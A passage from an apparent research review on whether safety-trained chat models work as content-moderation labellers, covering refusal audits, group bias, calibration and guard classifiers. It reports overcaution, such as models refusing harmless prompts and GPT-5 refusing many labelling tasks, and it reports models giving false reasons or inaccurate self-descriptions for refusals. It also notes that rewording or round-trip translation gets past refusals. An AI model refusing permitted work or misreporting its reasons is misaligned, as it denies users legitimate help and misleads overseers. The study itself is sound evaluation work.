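| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 56% | 19% |

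All four models gave the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories. On copyright infringement, for example, o4-mini described an absolute rule, GPT-4.1 an adaptive one, and the other two conditional ones. Models that described the same type of rule could still behave differently. All four described an absolute ban on helping to poison or hunt animals, but their consistency in that category ranged from 0.21 for Llama to 0.72 for o4-mini.

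The lowest scores came from religious proselytizing. DeepSeek-V3.1 described an absolute rule against it but, when asked, wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as a path to enlightenment. It also complied with nearly every other request in the category. Most people would think it was right to comply, so the fault lies in the model's description of itself, not its behaviour.

### What the consistency score measures

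The rules in this audit are the models' own descriptions, which may differ from what OpenAI, DeepSeek or Meta intended. Mittal acknowledges this, and also that the five questions may push a model towards firmer commitments than it would otherwise make. A low score could therefore mean that the model refuses inconsistently, or that it applies a rule fairly consistently but describes it badly.

A more serious problem with the scoring is that a model could do extremely well by refusing everything. Every type of rule predicts a refusal for every SORRY-Bench prompt, since those prompts have no educational purpose or fictional frame that might excuse them. All 14,072 mismatches came from that set, so a category's score is close to the share of its harmful prompts that the model refused. o4-mini comes close to refusing everything. All its valid replies to OR-Bench were refusals, although most requests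 in that set are harmless.

GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek and Llama also looks like a result of the scoring. About 113 of its 1,879 mismatches (6%) involve adaptive rules. Its consistency on those rules is 0.64, which implies that only about 310 prompts were scored across 32 categories, or ten per category. Mittal seems to have scored adaptive rules only on the original requests, but the other rules on the rewordings too. All four models refused the rewordings much less often. On absolute rules, the three models' scores are much closer, at 0.32, 0.26 and 0.21.

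o4-mini's 0.80 leaves out the 13 categories (29%) in which it gave no testable rule. If those count as failures, the score drops to 0.57. GPT-4o, which Mittal used as a second judge, would have moved a further 13 of o4-mini's categories into the untestable group. Mittal also ran all four models through Microsoft's Azure service and counted a block by Azure's own content filter as a refusal by the model. When o4-mini "refused" to explain how to hunt down a human, for instance, the request had never reached it.

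The choice of judge probably matters less. Mittal wrongly describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the four models, but GPT-4o's judgments matched DeepSeek's on 156 of 180 rules and showed no sign that DeepSeek's were biased in its own favour.

The last two columns of the table are the most useful to a moderator. Rewording a request cut GPT-4.1's refusals from 67% to 23%, and even o4-mini's fell by 19 points. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because Mittal first looked for refusals with a list of 48 stock phrases, and an English list would miss a refusal written in Chinese. But that probably doesn't explain the whole 44-point fall. People who want to get round a platform's rules already use odd spellings and slang, and a filter that relied on refusals would let more of their posts through.

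### Over-refusal and harmful answers

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, compared how often models refuse harmless prompts with how often they produce harmful content in reply to toxic ones. Across 21 open models and about 7.1 million prompts and replies, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, though with so few models a moderate link in either direction could still exist. On OR-Bench, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both.

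A model can give few harmful answers and still have a low detection rate. Al Hasan and Biswas count a reply to a toxic prompt as safe if the model refuses or if it answers without doing harm, for example by correcting a false premise. Someone who counted refusals as "violating" verdicts would miss every toxic prompt that the model answered harmlessly. As a model gets better at answering hostile text decently, its refusals become less informative about the text.

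The false positive rate also depends heavily on the test. Llama-3-8B refused 3% of harmless prompts built from Wikipedia text, 4% of those in XSTest, 11% in OR-Bench and 17% in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups. ToxiGen is probably the most like social media posts, because its items are mostly remarks about people rather than requests for help. If one post in a hundred violated the policy, a model with a 17% false positive rate would be correct in fewer than 6% of its flags, even if it caught every violation.

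Two chat models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, judged all the replies. Their judgments agreed almost perfectly on which models over-refused ($r$ = 0.99), but much less on which gave harmful answers ($r$ = 0.36). Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers on ToxiGen was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges had only a one-line description of harmful content, so each presumably relied on its own training to decide what else counted as harmful.

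### The group named in the request

Meta's hateful-conduct policy applies to every nationality, religion and sex, so an insult to the French breaks it just as an insult to Mexicans does. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether chat models refuse hateful requests as consistently across groups. They wrote 800 templates for such requests, each with a blank for the target, and filled the blank with each of 41 groups. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using two safety settings for Gemini.

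Every prompt asked for something hateful, so a model that followed a rule like Meta's would have refused at the same rate for every group. Instead, Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the lowest. Among religions, requests about Jews and Muslims drew the most refusals and requests about Taoists the fewest. Llama and Gemini also refused more often when the target was transgender people than men or women. The differences between groups were statistically significant for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o.

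Khorramrouz and Levy also combined groups, which added 9,600 prompts. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate well above that for the nationality or religion alone. Adding "men" or "women" to a nationality or religion usually gave a rate between those of the two combined groups taken separately.

The researchers ran each prompt only once and had each model classify its own less obvious replies. Human annotators found the labels very accurate for full refusals but poor at separating partial refusals from plain compliance. The main comparison relies on full refusals, so it should still hold.

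Nobody appears to have decided that these models should protect some groups more than others. A platform might want such a policy on the grounds that hatred of some groups does more damage, but that would be a decision for the platform to make and publish. The extra protection also disadvantages the people it is supposed to help. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people, nearly twice its average. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

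Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups, but their figures give this little support. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its worst result for any group, but in most of the other models the rates for disability were not unusual. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers less often for mental disability than for any of the other 12 groups.

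### Language and location

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, the largest audit across countries. They wrote 1,118 sensitive statements and questions on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and general dangers, translated them into 13 languages, and sent them through connections in 12 countries. They instructed the models only to respond to the statement. Many of the hate-speech items express contempt for a group and contain no request, so this audit comes closer than most to showing how a chat model handles a post.

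Across all the models, only 8.5% of replies to hate speech were outright refusals, so a platform that flagged only the items the models refused would have missed about eleven in twelve. Another measure, which Lipphardt and colleagues call soft moderation, covers evasions, disclaimers, partial answers and misinformation, and 52.5% of replies showed it. Nearly all of the outright refusals also counted as soft moderation, so about 53% of replies showed at least one of the two.

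Soft moderation is a very broad category. When a user wrote that gay people are a burden to society and Gemini replied that it strongly disagreed, the researchers' custom classifier counted the reply as softly moderated. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, serving as judges, did not. Across all topics, the custom classifier found soft moderation in 54% of replies, while the two chat models found it in about 16%. A reply that argues with a hateful statement does suggest that the model detected the hate. But a platform would need a second classifier to extract that judgment from the reply, so asking the model for a label would be simpler.

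Moderation differed clearly by language. The models refused 13.3% of German prompts outright, about twice the rate for English. Soft moderation was most common for Zulu prompts, at 24.9%, compared with 14.3% for German. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that the models saw little Zulu in training and err on the side of caution. This would fit the earlier finding that a multilingual model can detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse at different rates.

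The evidence on location is weaker. Connections from Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable there. The Russian figure therefore gives more weight to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most restrictive model in the study, and excludes GPT-4.1, the least restrictive. Comparisons within one model are fairer. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics in over 50% of cases from India, about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil. But the researchers drew up to half the statements at random, so the statements tested may have differed between countries.

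The choice of model mattered most. On German statements about sexuality, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54% of replies and GPT-4.1 moderated 7%. On statements about religion in China, DeepSeek's online service moderated 41%, the downloadable version of the same model about 24%, and GPT-4o mini under 2%. The gap between the two DeepSeek versions suggests that the company adds something to the online service that an outsider could not discover by studying the downloadable version.

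### The same page a few weeks later

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tracked refusals over the summer of 2025 by asking models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Refusals were rare overall, at 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5 and about 2.6% for DeepSeek, but they clustered by topic. DeepSeek refused 31% of pages on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

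Refusal rates also changed without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusals of abortion pages rose from zero to 20%. These jumps are smaller than they look, because most topics had at most about ten pages, and the rise for abortion came from two pages. The researchers mention the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion medication as possible causes, but they have no evidence of a link.

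They sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each to check that the change was more than chance. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and gave evasive answers the other 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page without objection in the regular runs. A single try can therefore give the less likely result, and a platform that submitted each post once would treat some identical posts differently.

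The models' stated reasons for refusing were little help in working out a rule. GPT-4.1 cited length in 70% of its refusals, including that of a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but it repeated longer pages on more than 380 occasions. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence permits copying. GPT-5 declined to repeat the page "Ethnic stereotype" on the grounds that it contained derogatory stereotypes about protected groups. The page does contain them, but only to explain what they are, and Meta's policy would treat that as a discussion of hateful speech. GPT-5's stated reason did not distinguish between discussing hateful speech and engaging in it.

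### What OpenAI publishes

A developer's document is a better standard than a model's description of itself, because people wrote it and the company endorses it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, described one part as "fully covering all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse". By that description, a refusal that fits none of the listed reasons is a mistake.

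In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz reports that under this version models should comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content that the user supplies. "Restricted" covers hazardous information and sensitive personal data, and "sensitive" covers material such as erotica and gore. The exception is sexual content involving minors, which the model should not produce even by transforming the user's own text. A label exposes the user to less harmful text than a translation does, so the permission ought to extend to moderation requests, as it explicitly did in the example policy that Mu and colleagues used.

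By this standard, GPT-5 should probably have repeated the page on ethnic stereotypes, if repetition counts as transformation. Nothing in the summary supports GPT-4.1's objections to length either. OpenAI has since reorganised the document, but the 2025 versions were current when the models gave these responses. The models' refusals therefore depart from both OpenAI's written rules and the models' own accounts of those rules.

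### What perfect adherence would achieve

Even if a model followed the Model Spec perfectly, its refusals would be an unreliable sign that a post is hateful. It would label nearly any post on request, so a refusal could be informative only when the post was sent without instructions. The Model Spec tells the model to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups, but this rule covers what the model writes. A model can obey it by refusing to respond to a hateful post or by explaining why the post is wrong. Both are good behaviour for an assistant, but only the refusal would count as a flag.

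A platform might instead use OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) as its rulebook and ask the model which posts break it. This would work for flagrant cases, since nearly everyone forbids threats and sexual content involving minors. In other cases, the document and a platform's rules serve different purposes. The *Model Spec*'s goals include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which is sensible for a company whose product writes the text, but a platform that hosts other people's words faces different risks. The document also bars models from helping with targeted political manipulation, whereas a social network may allow a party's appeal to young voters. A general guide to an assistant's conduct is also unlikely to produce Meta's rule that users may argue for gender limits on teaching jobs but not on most others.

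There is also a limit that no improvement in the document could remove. Take two policies, $A$ and $B$, that disagree about a share $d$ of posts. A classifier that gives each post one fixed verdict must be wrong under one policy or the other whenever they disagree, so its error rates satisfy

$$e_A + e_B \ge d$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts that contain slurs, 400 are quotations or reclaimed uses, which Meta allows in ordinary posts but bars in advertisements. Even a well-trained refusal boundary treats each post the same way under both policies, so it will make at least 400 mistakes across the two, and at least 200 under one of them. The only way to avoid this is to tell the model which policy applies and ask for a verdict under it. The platform is then using a prompted classifier, and the relevant output is the label it returns.

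## Labelling experiments: does safety training help or hurt?

The cleanest test of whether safety training makes a chat model a better labeller would be to give copies of one model different amounts of refusal training and have them all label the same posts. Mu and colleagues have come closest so far, observing that a model tuned only for helpfulness labelled disallowed content more precisely. Other researchers have compared models that differ in many ways besides safety training.

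### Aligned and "uncensored" models

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared how well "censored" models, which had heavy safety training, and "uncensored" models, which had very little, detected explicit and implicit hate speech. The censored models reached 69.0% strict accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored ones. Assigning the models a political persona also swayed the censored ones less.

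Researchers usually call accuracy strict when only exactly the right label earns credit, so a refusal or a rambling answer counts as wrong. Selvaganapathy and Nasim's abstract uses the term without defining it, and the definition could matter a great deal here. Their 2025 preprint of the study reported 78.7% for the censored models and the same 64.1% for the uncensored ones. The censored models' lead therefore shrank from 14.6 points in the preprint to 4.9 in the later version, and neither abstract explains the change.

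A change in how the researchers counted refusals would fit this pattern, because it would mostly affect the models that refuse. If the preprint excluded refusals and the final version counted them as errors, the censored models would have refused about 12% of the posts (1 − 69.0/78.7). This is a guess, and a different selection of censored models would explain the drop equally well.

The conclusions also became more cautious. In the preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim described safety alignment as a "strong ideological anchor" that made models resist personas. In the published version, they say only that better performance and greater resistance went together, and they attribute the differences to "censorship-as-deployed rather than safety alignment in isolation". The later reading is right, because deployed models also differ in size, training data and the filters around them, and people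 often make an uncensored model by retraining an open one to stop refusing, which can damage other skills. The five-point lead is therefore weak evidence that safety training improves labelling, but it counts against the idea that removing the guardrails gives a platform a more objective moderator.

Neither set of models did well in absolute terms. All the models failed badly on irony, were overconfident, and were much more accurate on hate against some groups than others.

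### War posts labelled as neutral

Safety training may make models avoid taking a position even when a text clearly takes one. Rogers and Zhang (2025) found a possible example in *A bias towards neutrality?*. They collected over 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and used GPT-3.5 to summarise the narratives in the posts and label each as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. Subject experts who reviewed the results changed many "neutral" labels to "pro-Russian".

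To see whether guardrails were responsible, Rogers and Zhang gave the same posts and instructions to Llama-2, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon-7B. In an earlier experiment, Llama-2 had refused most often to complete prompts that invite stereotypes, such as "why are older men", followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon.

All four models labelled most posts neutral, whereas the experts had found most of them pro-Russian. The models ranked in the same order as on the stereotype prompts, with Llama-2 choosing neutral most often and Falcon least often. But the differences were small, whereas the models had varied widely on the stereotype prompts. Two random rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so the match could be chance. It could also reflect differences in developer, training data or skill in Chinese.

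Rogers and Zhang print labels for five sample narratives, all of which the experts considered pro-Russian:

| Subject of the post | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of a Ukrainian who had insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother | Neutral | Pro-Russian | Pro-Russian | Pro-Ukrainian |
| A British man who left his family for a Ukrainian refugee | Neutral | Pro-Ukrainian | Neutral | Pro-Ukrainian |
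| Criticism of sanctions | Pro-Russian | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Russians' trust in Putin | Pro-Russian | Pro-Russian | Pro-Russian | Pro-Russian |
| Hungary's refusal to back sanctions on Russian nuclear energy | Neutral | Pro-Russian | Neutral | Neutral |

Five examples are too few to settle much, but guardrails alone don't seem to explain the errors. Falcon, the least guarded model, agreed with the experts only once, and two of its four errors were "pro-Ukrainian" labels rather than "neutral" ones. In the first row, Llama-2's summary had Russian forces capturing the mother, which is a misreading rather than excessive caution.

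Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, which defined a neutral narrative as one that gives factual updates without assigning blame. The Hungarian story fits that definition. The experts were judging each story's role in a stream of propaganda, which a model reading one post at a time would have trouble inferring. The experts also corrected GPT-3.5's labels instead of starting from scratch, and Rogers and Zhang did not repeat the runs to check that the labels were stable. The models are also now several generations old.

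The possibility is still worth testing properly, because a moderator with this bias would miss violations presented as news. One of the narratives the experts relabelled used personal stories to stigmatise Ukrainian refugees, and a model that classified such a story as just a report about a failed relationship would leave it up.

### Refusing to work on hateful text

Safety training can also make a model refuse a task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* tested nine models on rewriting toxic text inoffensively. On HateXplain, a dataset with many references to social groups, Mixtral refused 32.5% of items, Mistral 26.4% and GPT-3.5 19.4%. On ParaDetox, another English dataset, Mixtral refused only 3.7%, the lowest rate of the nine. A model's refusal rate on one kind of hateful text is evidently a poor predictor of its rate on another.

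These figures include replies that did the rewriting but added moral advice, so outright refusals were rarer. Only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain items contained swear words, so swearing was not the main trigger. The share of texts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the datasets, and the share about religion was 1.49 times as high. Translating the English text into Chinese, rewriting it in Chinese and translating it back cut refusals from 11.8% to 1.1%, although the content was just as hateful.

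Rewriting differs from labelling, however, because a model that rewrites a hateful post has to produce a version of its message, while a labeller only has to output a word. Refusal rates vary greatly even among writing tasks. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) had several models write replies countering hateful posts, and only Cohere's model refused, on at most 0.9% of inputs.

Most recent models rarely refuse to label content, but GPT-5 is an exception. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, asked nine models to classify 1,178 posts that combined text with an image. They gave each model a definition of hate speech and told it to act as an expert safety classifier. Eight of the models refused fewer than 1% of the posts, and several, including GPT-5-mini, refused none, while GPT-5 refused 261 (22%).

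Sun and colleagues labelled the text, the image and the combination separately, so GPT-5's refusals can be compared with each label. Of the 261 refused posts, 152 were hateful overall and 109 were not. GPT-5 refused about 33% of the hateful posts and 15% of the others, so its refusals were some indication of hate, but they depended largely on the wording. Among posts whose text looked hateful on its own, GPT-5 refused about 49% of those that were harmless when combined with the image, but only 36% of those that were hateful overall. Satire and counter-speech are often harmless posts of this kind, with ugly words in a context that reverses their meaning.

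The 22% rate doesn't predict what a platform would see, because Sun and colleagues designed the dataset to be difficult, partly by having models write captions and then inserting slurs, and nearly 40% of the test posts were hateful. The comparison with GPT-5-mini is more useful because it shows that two models from the same developer and generation can behave very differently on the same task.

Sun and colleagues also reduced GPT-5's refusals to 77, or 6.5%, by changing the procedure. A second model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, first argued both sides, listing signs of hate as a prosecutor and answering them as a defender, and GPT-5 then judged the arguments. They suggest that, for a safety-trained model, judging arguments about a post resembles producing hate speech less than analysing the post directly does. A simpler possibility is that the defender's explanation of the context made harmless posts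 look harmless. This would fit the especially large fall in refusals of harmless posts with hateful-looking text, from 90 to 12.

With Google's Gemini models, the problem is often a filter that blocks the reply. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of detecting mental health crises, found that Gemini-2.5-Pro returned nothing for 14 of 600 items because the service had marked them as prohibited content. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini's safety layer refused about 1.1% of items overall, but the rate was about 4.8% in searches related to nudity and near zero for gambling and alcohol. The audit therefore underestimated how common nudity was. A platform would likewise be missing labels for the content it most needed to classify.

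### How to count a refusal

A refused post has no label, so someone has to decide how to score it. Suppose a test set contains 200 hateful posts and a model refuses to label 30 of them. It flags 153 of the other 170. The set also contains 2,000 permitted posts, of which the model refuses 100 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 1,900. The same replies give very different results:

| Treatment of refusals | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
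|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 153/170 = 90% | 95/1,900 = 5% | 153/248 = 62% |
| Count them as "allowed" | 153/200 = 76.5% | 95/2,000 = 4.75% | 153/248 = 62% |
| Count them as "flagged" | 183/200 = 91.5% | 195/2,000 = 9.75% | 183/378 = 48% |

Dropping refusals makes the model look better because it removes posts the model failed to handle. A platform still has to decide what to do with those posts. If it leaves them up by default, the model catches 76.5% of all hateful posts. If it flags them all, it catches another 30 hateful posts but wrongly flags another 100 permitted ones, which doubles the false positive rate.

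In general, if a model refuses a share $r$ of violating posts and catches a share $T_a$ of the ones it answers, then recall is

$$T_{\text{allowed}} = (1-r)\,T_a \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_{\text{flagged}} = r + (1-r)\,T_a$$

depending on whether refusals count as "allowed" or "flagged". The gap between the two is exactly $r$. The same formulas give the false positive rate when $r$ is the share of permitted posts refused and $T_a$ the share of answered ones wrongly flagged.

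In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5's results depended heavily on how its refusals were counted. On the yes-or-no version of the task, it caught 68% of the hateful posts it answered. If its refusals there were split between hateful and other posts as they were on the version with several categories of hate, its recall was about 46% counting refusals as "allowed" and 79% counting them as "flagged". Counting them as flagged would also have raised its false positive rate from about 22% to 34%.

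Sun and colleagues left refusals out of their scores. On the version with several categories, GPT-5 therefore had an accuracy of 80.5%, the best of the nine models when asked directly. Counting its refusals as errors lowers that to about 63%, which puts it eighth. The prosecutor-and-defender procedure then looks even more valuable, because it raises that figure to about 81%.

Researchers have not agreed on how to score refusals. *CRADLE Bench* gives results both with blocked items dropped and with them counted as errors, but its main comparison drops them. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) counted every content-policy refusal of a hateful-meme test item as "hateful" and assigned it a confidence of 0.9. This treats a refusal as a correct detection, but GPT-5 refused many harmless posts. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, told models to choose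 a label even when uncertain and not to refuse. That avoids missing labels, but it doesn't show how often the models would have refused under ordinary instructions.

Automatic detection of refusals adds its own errors. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on bias tests, counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or was shorter than 50 characters. The paper then checked many of the matches by hand, and it didn't apply the length rule to one-character ratings. On a moderation task with one-word answers, that rule would classify every valid label as a refusal.

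A platform could also send refused posts to human reviewers. In the worked example, they would review 130 of 2,200 posts, or about 6%. If the reviewers were always right, recall would be 91.5% with no additional false positives. At GPT-5's refusal rate, they would review more than a fifth of all posts, and the model would save much less work.

### Harmless posts that look harmful

When models do give labels, many of their errors come from reacting to surface features. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7b and Mixtral often labelled harmless statements hateful when they mentioned social groups or sensitive subjects. A typical example was a news headline about vandals targeting a Black woman's home. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and leaned slightly towards missing hate. These models are old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training,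 but the paper showed that models can mislabel harmless text as hateful, much as they refuse harmless requests in chat.

Offensive words explain only some of the false positives in LLM moderation. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on comments that human annotators had judged harmless, and every model wrongly flagged a larger share of those with offensive terms. Yet about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no such terms, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the comment "Yes you are" toxic. One reason is that comments without offensive terms are far more common, making up 28,619 of the 30,000 comments in one sample, so even a low error rate produces many mistakes.

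Wang and colleagues also found that commercial models over-flagged less than open ones, and larger models less than smaller ones from the same group. Commercial chat models usually go through extensive safety training, so such training doesn't always produce an oversensitive labeller. Greater size and skill may outweigh any caution the training adds.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of profanity more directly by adding it to posts and removing it. They ran several open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on HateCheck, a set of test sentences written to distinguish hate from things that resemble it. Accuracy rose sharply when they masked the swear words in harmless posts, such as a complaint that a train was late again, and fell sharply when they added a swear word to the end of harmless posts. The drop was greater for larger models, so using a larger model does not reliably prevent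 this error, even if larger models make fewer mistakes overall.

Masking profanity in hateful posts made the models miss more of them, but this result is harder to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the masked word was sometimes what made the post hateful. Asking the models to reason before answering helped the larger ones when swear words had been added to harmless posts but often made the smaller ones worse. Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier, was less affected by the edits, which suggests that training on the labelling task helps.

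Current models have a subtler version of the problem. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 1.25 million news comments labelled by crowd workers. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you", and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd worker, judged against the majority of the others, wrongly flagged 6% and 10% respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but accepted the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

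The association has some basis, since people use "you" when they insult each other, but they also use it to agree, advise and ask questions. All seven language models in the study had the bias, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open models. Showing a model the comment being replied to didn't remove the bias.

Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, while the crowd's majority considered only 7.6% toxic. Even if Haiku had caught every toxic comment, its precision could not have exceeded 35%. The models received the crowd workers' definitions of toxicity, so vague instructions don't fully explain the excess flags. Refusals played only a small part, though Yue and Vance excluded 198 discussion threads in which Sonnet answered at least one comment without choosing a permitted option. About 9% of the comments in those threads were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the sample they kept.

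### Hate without hateful words

A labeller that relies on surface features will also miss hate speech that lacks them. *Latent Hatred* (2021) examined 100 hateful posts that an earlier type of language model had missed. Of these, 15% used coded symbols and another 15% used irony. Others depended on an implied connection, as in "I like him and he's white", where the offence lies in the "and". The same model flagged too many tweets that contained words such as "Jew" and "Black". A model can therefore be too strict and too lenient at once, and lowering its threshold to catch more coded hate would make it wrongly flag more posts that merely mention a group.

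Newer models do better but still miss hateful text and flag harmless text. On *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate but 3 on implicit hate. When it got implicit hate wrong, it usually labelled it "not hateful." Only 7% of the hateful items in the dataset were implicit, so fine-tuning had taught the model to recognise explicit hate. GPT-5 missed less implicit hate but also flagged harmless metaphors.

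The posts used by Sun and colleagues show that surface features can badly mislead a capable model. On the yes-or-no task, GPT-4o correctly classified 95% of the posts whose text and image made the answer straightforward. Its accuracy was 39% on posts where either the text or the image looked hateful but the other made the post harmless, as when a caption condemned a transphobic meme. The hardest group contained hateful posts whose text and image each looked innocent, and harmless posts whose text and image each looked hateful. GPT-5-mini correctly classified only 12% of these, far worse than guessing.

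The prosecutor-and-defender procedure raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the hardest group to 62%, and GPT-4o's on the posts with one hateful-looking half to 77%. Some of the gain may come from Qwen3-VL-Plus, which supplied the arguments, but that model's own accuracy on the hardest group also rose, from 32% to 52%, when it played all three roles. But GPT-4o's accuracy on the straightforward posts fell from 95% to 90%, and such posts are probably far more common on a real platform than in a dataset built around difficult cases. The procedure also needs several model calls for each post. The prosecutor still missed some hateful posts that used unfamiliar slang, such as one that called women "dishwashers".

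## Confidence scores and the stability of verdicts

Even the most accurate labellers make many mistakes. Where a platform should set its confidence threshold for sending verdicts to people depends on what those mistakes cost. Suppose $s$ is the probability that a verdict is right, an error costs $c_{mis}$ and a review costs $c_{rev}$. If reviewers are always right, a review is worth its cost when

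$$(1-s)\,c_{mis} > c_{rev}$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the platform should review every verdict with less than a 95% chance of being right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, and at that ratio the platform should review only verdicts with less than a 36% chance of being right. In both cases the rule fails if the classifier's score differs from the real probability that the verdict is right.

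### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $N$ verdicts into $M$ bands by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band $B_m$, and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier gives 800 verdicts at 98% confidence, of which 84% are right, and 200 at 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 14 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 10% = 13.2%. A platform that acted automatically on the 800 would expect 16 mistakes but make 128. If a mistake costs as much as 20 reviews, those mistakes would cost more than three times as much as reviewing all 800 posts.

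A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. One that was right 80% of the time and always reported 80% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't show which verdicts to check.

The score itself can come from two places. A language model labels a post by generating a token such as "safe" or "unsafe", and software can read the raw score (logit) $z_i$ that the model gave each label and convert it into a probability:

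$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Alternatively, developers can prompt the model to state its confidence as part of its answer. This is the only option when a company hides the token probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4 mini.

### Guard classifiers

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard classifiers' token probabilities on twelve datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbots' responses, at 11.4%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so a platform can't infer much about calibration on its own posts from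 an average.

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen guards on seven datasets. The average ECE was 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 but 12.7% for its successor, Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 also did more than three times as badly as Llama Guard 3 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The largest Qwen3Guard model in the comparison was the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, yet its average ECE was 13.8%.

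Lek and colleagues also built a guard of their own, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average at 8.75%. Most guards read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score for a text $x$ is

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

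A positive score means "unsafe". In theory, the model has to account for the whole text and can't react to just one alarming phrase. That seems a plausible reason for better calibration, although LLaDA-Guard leads Llama Guard 3 by less than one point.

Small differences in expected calibration error (ECE) between papers mean little. On XSTest, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3, whereas Lek and colleagues measured 7.7%. Both papers describe the same ECE calculation, so the gap probably comes from details of how they ran the model.

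### General chat models

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open chat models on about 1,400 items from seven datasets, half of them harmful. Each model had to choose (A) to flag the item or (B) to leave it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The last two columns below show each model's error rate on all items and on the half for which its token probabilities indicated the most confidence.

| Model | False positive rate | Harmful items missed | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | Errors, all items | Errors, confident half |
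|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
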